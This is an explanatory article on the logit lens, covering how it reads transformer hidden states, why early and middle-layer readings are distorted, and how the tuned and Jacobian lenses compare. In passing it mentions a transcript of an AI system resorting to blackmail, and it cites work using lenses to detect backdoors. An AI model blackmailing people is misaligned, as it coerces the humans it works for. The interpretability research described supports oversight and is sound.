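# What the logit lens can and cannot show about a language model's internal answers

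## What does the logit lens compute?

The logit lens is a technique for reading the intermediate layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers and converts the last layer's output into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, which gives a ranking of words at that layer. Researchers use these rankings to follow how a prediction develops, and some use them to argue that a model had an answer inside it that it did not give. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

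### From text to prediction

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which the lens was first tested, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that brings the lens to non-experts, notes that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. At every position in a text, the model predicts the next token. Chat users don't see most of these predictions, because only the one at the last position adds to the reply.

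Internally the model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each token, and each layer then modifies that vector. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The paper compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.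 The vector at one token position after layer l is the hidden state, written h_l.

Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction.

- Final normalisation rescales the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries (the square root of their average square). Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor, the gain, and LayerNorm also adds a learned offset.
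- The unembedding matrix, W_U, holds one vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's vector with the normalised hidden state is that token's logit, its raw score.
- Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities that sum to 1.

### The formula

For a model with L layers, the output at a given position is softmax(W_U · norm(h_L)). The logit lens replaces the last hidden state with an earlier one:

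softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The result, a probability for every token in the vocabulary, is the readout at layer l.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula from the fact that every layer adds to the stream. The last hidden state therefore equals h_l plus the updates from all the layers after l. The model normalises this sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The logit lens does the same with the later updates set to zero, so its readout at layer l is the output the model would give if all later layers added nothing. At the last layer there are no later updates to drop, so the readout is identical to the model's real output.

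Implementations vary a little. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, takes two readouts per layer, one before attention and one before the MLP. Short descriptions often leave out the normalisation. For example, *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens simply as a projection of the residual stream through the unembedding matrix. But the normalisation has a large effect on the numbers, as even a very small model can show.

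### A worked example

Suppose a model has hidden states with two entries, RMSNorm with a gain of 1, and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its unembedding matrix has the vectors (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". The hidden state after some layer is (4, 3).

The average of the squared entries is (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5, and its square root is about 3.54. Dividing the entries by this gives a normalised state of about (1.13, 0.85). The dot products are 2.26 for Paris, 1.70 for Rome and −1.98 for "the", and softmax turns them into 63%, 36% and 1%.

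The state (0.4, 0.3) points in the same direction as (4, 3) but is a tenth as long. Its root mean square is also a tenth as large, so the normalised state is again (1.13, 0.85) and the readout is the same. Without normalisation, the long state would give Paris 88% and Rome 12%, and the short one would give Paris 49%, Rome 40% and "the" 11%. Because normalisation discards length, a percentage in a readout reflects the hidden state's direction, not its length. A vector that is tiny compared with what later layers will add can therefore produce a reading as confident as a large one.

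To see what "if all later layers added nothing" means, suppose the toy model has three layers. Its state after layer 2 is (4, 3), and layer 3 adds (−2, 2).

| After layer | Hidden state | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −2) | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 3 (output) | (2, 5) | 17% | 82% | 1% |

The model answers Rome. The top answer in the readout at layer 2 is Paris, which is what the model would have produced if layer 3 had added a vector of zeros.

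### The 2020 post on GPT-2

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. According to the post, most earlier work on the insides of transformers had looked at attention, meaning which earlier words a layer draws on. Instead, nostalgebraist gave the largest GPT-2 model part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and decoded the model's intermediate hidden states.

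The results appear as a grid, and most later work uses much the same format. The horizontal axis lists the token positions, with the input token at the bottom of each column and the token that actually came next at the top. The vertical axis lists the layers, from 0 to 47. Each cell holds the top-ranked token for one position at one layer, the shading gives its logit, and an outline marks the cells whose top token matches the model's final choice. Each column therefore shows how a single prediction develops from the early layers to the last. Some tools, such as PatchLens, put positions in rows and layers in columns, so a prediction develops from left to right.

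Readers new to these grids can easily misread them, because the cells above an input token contain guesses about the token *after* it. Above the fragment "aut", in "We train GPT-3, an aut", some intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and later ones ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", the intermediate guess was "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma, while the next word in the abstract is "billion". After "GPT-3, an", the grid showed "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong for that text but sensible English. Fragments such as "oregressive" are normal because the readout ranks tokens, and many words span several tokens. For the same reason, Lincroft and colleagues point out that the lens works best on prompts whose continuation is a single predictable token, and that even a trailing space in the prompt changes which token the model produces.

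In nostalgebraist's examples, the top token generally progressed from nonsense in the earliest layers to shallow guesses of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, although some of these phases were sometimes missing. Because the top token is only one of 50,257 in the ranking, the post also tracked how each layer ranked the model's eventual choice. By the middle of the network, that choice usually ranked near the top, even when another token ranked first.

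The post also measured the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between each layer's readout and the final one. It changed abruptly at the first layer, then fell smoothly with depth. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately and works on predictions from then on. A commenter objected that KL divergence is not a distance and cannot be used to draw a path from input to output. nostalgebraist accepted this and added plots comparing each layer's readout with the *input* token. These still showed a fast change after the first layer, but a far smaller one. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is well above the bottom of the vocabulary but far too low to appear in a grid of top tokens.

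One of the test texts shows why that matters. It used the word "plasma" twice, in two parallel sentences, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second occurrence. At the position where the model made this prediction, "plasma" ranked poorly until the last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the later layers preserved the input token to a degree that nostalgebraist called striking. The model evidently kept enough of the word to copy it, at a position where a reader interested in the second prediction would not have looked. In the post, nostalgebraist cautions that the lens shows some of what happens in the network, and that the hidden states probably contain other information that logits over tokens cannot reveal.

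In a May 2021 notebook, nostalgebraist extended this work by applying the lens to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and the GPT-Neo family, and by examining the contributions of attention and MLP separately. The plain lens failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, according to Belrose and colleagues. Nostalgebraist therefore introduced a variant that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers between it and the hidden state being studied, which helped only partly.

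### Why a middle layer is readable at all

Training requires only the final hidden state, not the intermediate ones, to be decodable with the unembedding matrix. To illustrate this, nostalgebraist imagined a network that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way. The intermediate states would still contain all the information, but the lens would return gibberish.

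Two features of transformers make such rotations unlikely. The main one is the residual connection, which means that each layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it. A layer can leave its input almost unchanged by adding a vector near zero, so a direction that means "Paris" after layer 20 still means "Paris" after layer 21 unless training changes it. The other is weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights. For illustration, if one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1² = 1, but if ten layers each make a tenth of that change, the total penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Weight decay therefore favours many small changes over a few large ones.

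Belrose and colleagues found experimental support for this picture of a prediction that improves step by step in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. They skipped one layer at a time. Skipping the first ruined the model's predictions, but skipping any other made them only imperceptibly worse, which suggests that neighbouring layers represent things in similar ways. They also found that each layer's update pointed in a direction that lowers the prediction error at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak in absolute terms (a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in size), but far stronger than random vectors of that dimension would show. However, the skipping test is less drastic than the lens, because it removes one layer and lets the others respond, whereas a readout at layer 16 of the same model drops every later layer.

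John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the additive structure of the residual stream does not guarantee that a middle state, decoded with the last layer's matrix, represents what the model will output. A late hidden state is a sum of all the layers' contributions, but each later contribution depends non-linearly on the current state, so a change in the middle of the network does not carry through to the end in any simple form. Hewitt thinks residual connections may well make such methods work better than one would expect, but that each method has to demonstrate this by its results. That seems right. Residual connections explain how the lens could work on GPT-2, but a sensible-looking readout there does not establish that it works on another model or at another depth, which has to be tested separately.

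The logit lens assumes that representations use "the same coordinates in all layers", a phrase from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens and the earlier tuned lens both apply a correction for each layer before the unembedding step. If the correction changes nothing, either one is identical to the logit lens.

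### How the lens differs from a probe

Before the logit lens, researchers usually used linear probes to find out what a hidden state contains. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a word is a noun, collects many hidden states from one layer, labels each one, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new examples, the property can be recovered from that layer. According to Barez and colleagues, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in hidden states.

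The logit lens needs no labels and no training. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), a teaching page from David Bau's research group, motivates the method by contrasting it with probing, which requires training a separate classifier for every layer and deciding beforehand which labels to look for. The lens works on any model with open weights, and because its readout covers the entire vocabulary, it can reveal a word that nobody thought to test for. A classifier trained on correct labels can also learn to solve the task by itself, in which case its accuracy partly reflects its own training. The logit lens avoids this problem because it has no parameters of its own to train.

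The lens registers only what lines up with the vectors of output tokens, whereas a probe can pick out any direction in the hidden state that training finds useful. Suppose the toy states had a third entry and all three token vectors had a zero there. A probe could read that entry exactly. In the readout, changing it from 0 to 5 would only lower Paris from 66% to 61%, because normalisation would shrink the other two entries, and the order of the tokens would stay the same. Real models are less clear-cut, but Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings interact mostly with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. Layers can use most of the other dimensions to pass information that has little to do with the next word.

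An experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues suggests how much information hidden states can hold. They showed vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, pictures of three to ten simple objects and asked for a one-word answer about whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of background objects that the question had not mentioned, though the target's position on a grid was harder to recover. A logit lens readout of the same hidden states ranks candidates for the first word of the reply, so "Yes" and "No" should rank high and "purple" should not. We therefore can't conclude from the absence of "purple" near the top that the hidden states lack information about the colour.

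Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a probe measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the model uses it. The lens has the same limit, because a token's place at the top of a readout doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Three statements that a cell invites

The middle row of the toy table supports claims of very different strength, and papers on the logit lens readily move from one claim to another.

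"The readout ranks Paris first" is arithmetic. It concerns one vector and one matrix, and anybody with the weights can check it.

The logit lens shows, by construction, what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, and most explanations describe it this way. Lincroft and colleagues call it the choice the model would make if it had to commit right now. Fedzechkina and colleagues, more carefully, call it the prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream. But nobody trained or runs this shortened network, and its output can be a poor guide to what the full network is doing. In one PatchLens example, the prompt begins "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. A model that stopped there would continue with "The Eiffel Tower France". This ranking makes far more sense as a sign that information about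 the tower's location is present by layer 20 than as a draft of the next word. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, is cautious for a related reason. Training does not prepare intermediate states for the final unembedding matrix, so their readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. The study uses only the last ten layers and treats what it finds there as a sign that something is decodable, without claiming direct causal evidence.

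"The model believes the answer is Paris" is a much stronger claim. nostalgebraist wrote of what GPT "believes" after each step, keeping the word in quotation marks. Later writers have tended to drop them: the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a readout as the "current belief of the model", though it adds that the readout may be noisy in early layers. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, since the agent could have made the predicted change already. On average, logit-lens readouts give some tokens more probability than the final output does and others less, so someone who knew the pattern could predict how the probabilities would change. This means that the sequence of readouts is not a record of a model's beliefs, though it does not rule out that the model has something like beliefs.

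Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10. Information that the model relies on may also never reach the top of any readout. The toy model's output was Rome, but we can't tell from the numbers whether layer 3 corrected a wrong answer, suppressed a right one, or finished a calculation in which Paris was only an intermediate result.

Lincroft and colleagues saw a newcomer run into this problem in a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students. The student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes show up in the intermediate layers of Llama-3.1-8B and gave it the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Though the ranking is suggestive, the student was reasonably still "not sure how I could use this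 to draw firm conclusions".

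## Why are its readings distorted in early and middle layers?

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer's hidden state already has the format the output step expects. Barez and colleagues call this the method's critical limitation. When the assumption fails, the lens still returns a complete ranking, with probabilities that look no different from those of an accurate reading. The distortion has several causes. Some push a correct answer far down the ranking, while others lift a token to the top for reasons unrelated to the answer.

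### Coordinates that change between layers

We can add the rotation that nostalgebraist imagined to the toy model. Suppose layer 2 turns its result, (4, 3), by 90 degrees to (−3, 4), and layer 3 turns it back before doing anything else. The model loses no information and its output stays the same. But the readout after layer 2, which gave Paris 63%, now gives Rome 91%, "the" 7% and Paris 2%.

Residual connections and weight decay make such a sudden turn unlikely in a real transformer, but a gradual one is still possible. To look for it, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each entry of the hidden state varies over a large body of text and which entries rise and fall together. They compared two layers by multiplying their matrices entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the norms of both matrices. Matching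 patterns score 1 even if one layer's vectors are much longer. After they removed two unusually large dimensions, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. They also note that the final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of earlier layers, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer in the final layer's format.

Covariance is indirect evidence, because a low score could mean that two layers hold different content in the same coordinates, and a rotation could leave the score at 1 if the states spread equally in all directions. In a more direct test from the same paper, Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for one layer to make its readouts match the model's final output as closely as possible, then applied it to a different layer. Prediction error rose only slightly between neighbouring layers, and rose more between layers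 with dissimilar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and error). Since the two tests agree, the drift in Pythia 12B is probably real and mostly gradual.

In a middle layer, the logit lens can miss a concept entirely. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times, includes a prompt that requires the model to keep a concept in mind without stating it. One model wrote of "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens, applied to the same hidden state, gave fragments of punctuation at around 0.001. This reading was chosen as a characteristic high-probability example, so it doesn't show how often such a gap occurs. Still, an analyst with only the logit lens would have been wrong to conclude that the sport was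 absent.

### Tokens that rank high on any prompt

The logit lens sets the updates from later layers to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, because those updates may be far from zero on average. A network can come to depend on that average as a fixed correction, which the lens omits.

Suppose the toy model's second layer adds (0, 4) to every state and the third layer subtracts it again. After the second layer, the state (4, 3) becomes (4, 7), and the readout changes from Paris 63% and Rome 36% to Paris 26% and Rome 73%. Every other prompt would show the same tilt towards Rome.

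Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They averaged each token's probability in a layer's readouts over every position in a large text sample, then compared these averages with those from the model's final output. A lens can get individual predictions wrong and still pass this test, as long as each token's average is right. In most layers, the logit lens's averages differed from the final output's by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, and the bias persisted until the very end of the network. A gap of that size means that the lens gave tokens the model commonly predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is about 75 times the size of the other.

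GPT-Neo was an unusually bad case, and its figures don't carry over to current models. On the opening of a well-known paper's abstract, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo before layer 21. Bias can also make an early trace look stronger than it is in a model where the lens seems to work. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post that tested two lenses on the smallest GPT-2, reports that subtracting a token bias moved the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. Most of the apparent success before the subtraction came from a preference for certain tokens that had little to do with the prompt. Without that correction, a rank of 43 in a vocabulary of 50,257 would look like an impressive early sign of a particular token.

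In the earliest layers, the top tokens may be close to arbitrary. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) grouped them by how common they are and found that most fell outside the thousand most frequent tokens. According to the paper, the lens fails to decode these layers, and the rare group dominates only because it contains tens of thousands of tokens. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would fall outside the most frequent thousand 98% of the time. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, describes the opposite problem, in which a few tokens dominate the distribution without reflecting what the hidden state contains. A top token in an early layer can therefore result from failed decoding or from a standing bias toward certain tokens.

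### Echoes of the input

The input token's embedding remains in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes the leftover embedding especially prominent in the lens's readout. If the toy model did this, the input "Paris" would enter the stream as (2, 0), the same vector used to score Paris in the output. The readout would then give Paris 93% before any layer had run, even though the model had not yet predicted anything.

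Belrose and colleagues found that the top token in BLOOM and OPT-125M, both from 2022, was often the input token rather than a plausible next word in more than half of the layers. In the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, the lens gave the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist's plots showed that the input token mostly drops out of the top ranks after the first layer. The same cell in two models' grids can therefore show the input token in one and a guess about the next word in the other.

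An echo gives accurate information about the input, but it becomes misleading when the prompt contains a candidate answer. In the question "Is the capital of Italy Paris or Rome?", a strong echo at the position of "Paris" would rank Paris first in layer after layer, which could easily be mistaken for an early wrong answer that the model later corrected. Reading only the last position of the prompt avoids the most obvious cases, because the input token there is usually a question mark or a word like "is". Echoes can still appear there, though, because attention can copy earlier tokens to that position.

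Related words can appear as well as exact copies. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on a variant of the Jacobian lens, reports that the variant's early-layer readout contained the Chinese for "of color" after the word "color", and "fifth" after "fourth". These examples come from a different lens, but they show that early states can hold words closely related to the input token. On a question about the fifth planet, a "fifth" that came from "fourth" would look like progress toward the answer.

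### A few very large entries

Hidden states often have a few dimensions whose values vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two such dimensions, which dominate the covariance of the layers that have them. Corrections trained on layers with these dimensions worked worse on layers without them than the other way round. A lens calibrated for one part of the network can therefore depend on a feature that another part lacks.

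Final normalisation spreads the effect to every token. In the toy model, a third entry of 5 that no token vector used lowered Paris's probability by only a few percentage points. If that entry is 100, the readout becomes Paris 37%, Rome 35% and "the" 28%. These probabilities are nearly equal, even though the other two entries are still 4 and 3.

The tokens kept their order because RMSNorm divides every token's score by the same positive number, which can't change the ranking, as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) note in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Ranks are therefore safer than probabilities when a layer has very large entries, but those entries can still change the ranking through the scores themselves. If the vector for "Rome" had a component of just 0.1 in the third dimension, Rome would overtake Paris, by 39% to 34%, because 0.1 times the huge third entry outweighs everything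 the first two entries contribute. The normalisation also multiplies each dimension by a learned gain that suits the last layer, where a dimension that is large in the middle of the network may have quite a different size.

A token's position also matters, because the first few tokens of a text can have far larger hidden states than the rest. For this reason, *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, a post on Qwen3.6-27B, skipped the first four tokens of each prompt when fitting its lens. These large states would distort a logit-lens readout if a few entries accounted for most of their length, as in the toy example.

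### Words longer than one token

A concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own in the unembedding matrix, so it can appear only as a fragment of its name or through a related word, even if the layer's coordinates match the final layer's perfectly.

The best-known examples come from the Jacobian lens, which shares this limit because it also ends with the unembedding matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a transcript in which an AI system turns to blackmail. The lens's top entries at one position were "black" and "ext", the second presumably from "extortion". When a question had photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, the lens's closest entry was "phot". A reader who knows the context can complete these fragments, but "black" in an unfamiliar transcript might only suggest a colour.

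The same paper measured the loss on 126 multi-hop prompts, which require the model to work out an intermediate concept that the text never names. The names of these concepts ranged from one to four tokens. The test counted how often the concept appeared in the top ten of the readout. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success rate fell sharply as the names grew longer, and averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help.

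This drop probably doesn't mean that the model represents long-named concepts less clearly. The paper's comparison method, the "template lens", builds one direction for each whole word by averaging hidden states from passages that end just before the word would appear. On the same prompts, its success rate stayed roughly constant at every length, so most of the missing concepts were recoverable from the hidden states. The template lens has its own weaknesses, including that it tends to jump ahead to the final answer in early layers and needs a list of words in advance. The paper doesn't include this test for the logit lens. Since the logit lens also has just one direction per token, it should miss long names in the same way, though perhaps not at the same rate.

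Gong and colleagues give a more optimistic account of the fragments. In five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, they found that the Jacobian lens could still read the first token of a concept whose name was up to four tokens long. When one prompt described the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, "black", the beginning of "black hole", ranked eighth at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their criterion was generous, because they counted a token as readable if it ranked in the top ten at any layer in a middle band. The type of name may matter too, because "black" is an ordinary word with a frequently used vector, unlike "phot".

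A readable fragment still doesn't identify the concept, since "black" can begin "black coffee" as well as "black hole". When Gong and colleagues gave the models the correct first token along with the prompt, the models completed the exact concept 89.9% of the time. Such completions are useful for suggesting candidates, but they are weak evidence about the hidden state, because the prompt describes the concept and a model could get from "black" to "black hole" using the description alone.

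Their test on split words avoids this problem. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and cut each in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". Then they checked whether the direction for the first piece was closer to the direction for its whole word than to the direction for any of the other 499. This held for 58% of the words in Qwen3.6-27B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B, 50% in Qwen3-14B, 48% in Llama-3.3-70B and 29% in Gemma-3-12B. Guessing would succeed about once in 500 tries, so the first pieces carry information about the whole words, but in three of the five models the test failed for about half the words or more.

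Names of people and places are also difficult because different answers can begin with the same token. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents that give in to a majority, takes the first token of each content word in a name, removes any token that two competing answers share, and keeps the best rank among the rest. Otherwise, a high rank for "John" would count as evidence for every competing answer that includes that name.

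For other writing systems, whether a readout is legible can depend on the tokenizer. *The Latin Substrate* illustrates its argument with the older Llama-2-13B, whose tokenizer has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Llama-3's tokenizer splits those characters into byte-level pieces, so its readouts show fragments of characters. Even with Llama-2, an analyst who tracks only the target characters can place the first sign of the answer too late. When the model converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the readouts between layers 20 and 40 showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the word's sound in Latin letters, before the Devanagari characters appeared.

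### Depth and model family

Recent measurements consistently show that the logit lens reads late layers much better than early ones. The layer where it starts to work varies between measurements and from model to model.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied versions of a 16-layer OLMo model trained to have particular quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food. It measured the total probability that the lens gave to words related to the quirk. At layer 7, this total was at or below the noise floor for nearly every version and condition, and the one exception was still about ten times weaker than the results at layers 14 and 15. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, performed well at both layer 7 and layer 14. Layer 7 therefore did contain information about the quirk, but a logit-lens study of that layer alone would have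 found almost nothing.

The layer at which the lens starts to give accurate readings can differ greatly, even between two audio language models. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the lens's top-token accuracy in Qwen2.5-Omni reached 40% in the middle layers, then climbed steadily towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero up to layer 18 and rose steeply at layer 21. Reading only the middle third of the layers would therefore have worked moderately well for Qwen2.5-Omni and failed completely for Kimi-Audio.

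*LatentLens* (2026) paired each of OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with different image encoders and judged whether the readouts at image positions made sense. In the lower layers, fewer than 25% of the readouts made sense in every combination. At layers 24 and 30, all the OLMo-based models reached 60–80%. Most of the other combinations also improved a good deal, but not Llama 3 with two of the encoders or Qwen2 with one of them. How readable Llama 3 and Qwen2 were in their late layers therefore depended on the encoder. Images are a hard case for a lens built on word vectors, so these percentages are weak evidence about text.

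How a model's layers are arranged can matter more than its age or size. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that Huginn-0125 keeps its hidden states close to the format of the output vocabulary. In its printed example, the logit lens finds the right word everywhere, though weakly. The states that gave only punctuation came from a different model on the same prompt.

These studies show that a layer range that is reliable in one model can't be assumed to be reliable in another. The range has to be found by testing the model in question, using answers the tester already knows. The studies can't be used to rank the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, because they use different tasks and measures of success.

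*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared three lenses on pretraining-style text and found that no two agreed in layers 0 to 33, where none gave meaningful readouts. The Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate concepts at around layer 38, but the logit lens mostly did not until about layer 62. The paper leaves open whether the first third of the network contains nothing that a model could put into words, or contains such content but the lenses fail to decode it.

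Examples in the R-lens post support the second explanation, at least in part. For the word "sushi", "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the post's modified lens, but only at layer 14 with the standard Jacobian lens. For "Verona", the modified lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the standard lens ranked it below 1,000 and never raised it in later layers. A model can retrieve such single-word associations without reasoning about the question, so these examples show that early layers hold some nameable content, but not that they hold finished answers.

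### Hidden answers and false ones

Coordinate drift mostly hides answers. The toy rotation produced a confident wrong city because the toy vocabulary has just three words. Among 50,000 or more tokens, a misread vector is far more likely to land on an unrelated fragment, which a reader will usually recognise as nonsense, than on a believable wrong answer. Very large entries also tend to hide answers by flattening the probabilities, although they can promote a wrong token if its vector uses the large dimension. So if the logit lens doesn't show an answer at a middle layer, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Kongmanee similarly notes that a layer where the logit lens has low accuracy may still contain a correct answer that another method could decode.

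Token bias and input echo are more likely to produce false answers, because they favour particular tokens, and one of those may be the token under investigation. If an early layer ranks "Paris" highly on every prompt, it will appear to have the correct answer to a question about France's capital. Input echo has the same effect for any answer that the prompt mentions. Averaging over more prompts reduces random noise but doesn't remove a constant preference for a token, which can then look like a reliable finding. Bias can also hide an answer by lowering the relevant token's rank.

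Word fragments can lead an analyst to miss a concept or to see one that isn't there. An analyst who searches for "photosynthesis" will miss "phot", and one who sees "black" after reading about a blackmail plot may conclude that the hidden state concerned blackmail when it concerned a black car. The second mistake is harder to catch, because the analyst chose the interpretation after seeing the fragment, and almost any fragment begins some word that would fit.

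## Do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens read the middle layers better?

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both transform a hidden state before passing it to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Researchers train the tuned lens's transformation so that its readouts match the model's final output as closely as possible. They calculate the Jacobian lens's transformation from the model's derivatives, without fitting it to the output. In the main comparison so far, on large models, the Jacobian lens was better at revealing intermediate concepts and the tuned lens was better at predicting the output. Whether the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in small models is less clear.

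### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps. They first added a constant vector, b_l, to stand in for the updates from later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. Each layer has its own vector, which stays the same for every input. They then added a matrix, A_l, which can rotate, stretch and mix the entries of the hidden state, to correct for the drift in coordinates between layer l and the last layer. The matrix and the constant together form an affine map, and the readout becomes:

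softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training changes only A_l and b_l, not the model. It adjusts them to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's readout and the model's final output at each position in the training text. The target is the model's whole distribution, even when the model is wrong. If the model gives Rome 82% and Paris 17% when the correct answer is Paris, the lens is trained to give the same probabilities. Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks, whereas a probe trained on correct labels can learn such facts.

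The map starts as the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, so an untrained tuned lens is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. The tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding matrix, so each layer needs only a fairly small map. For the largest GPT-2, A_l would have 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, whereas a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million. When Belrose and colleagues tried training a new unembedding matrix for each layer, training took considerably longer and often produced worse predictions.

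On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, but the tuned lens gave plausible predictions in earlier layers too. The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens. Across the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, it had lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning it gave more probability to the actual next tokens.

A tuned lens can also work after its model has been fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On web text, the transferred lens matched Vicuna's output almost as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, with a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. On chat data, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

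All of these measurements assess how well a readout predicts the next token. A lens could score very well on them without ever showing a concept that the model computes on the way to its answer.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is based on how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's final hidden states.

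A Jacobian is a matrix of these effects. The number in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of a final hidden state per unit change in entry j of the hidden state at layer l, provided the change is very small. Because a transformer is non-linear, the matrix depends on the prompt and on the position. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took an average:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

Here t is the position of the hidden state, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average, written E, runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to a model's pretraining data. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout is:

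softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, points out that the matrix reflects every layer after l. Fine-tuning those layers can therefore change the matrix, so an analyst comparing two versions of a model has to decide whether to fit a new J-lens for each.

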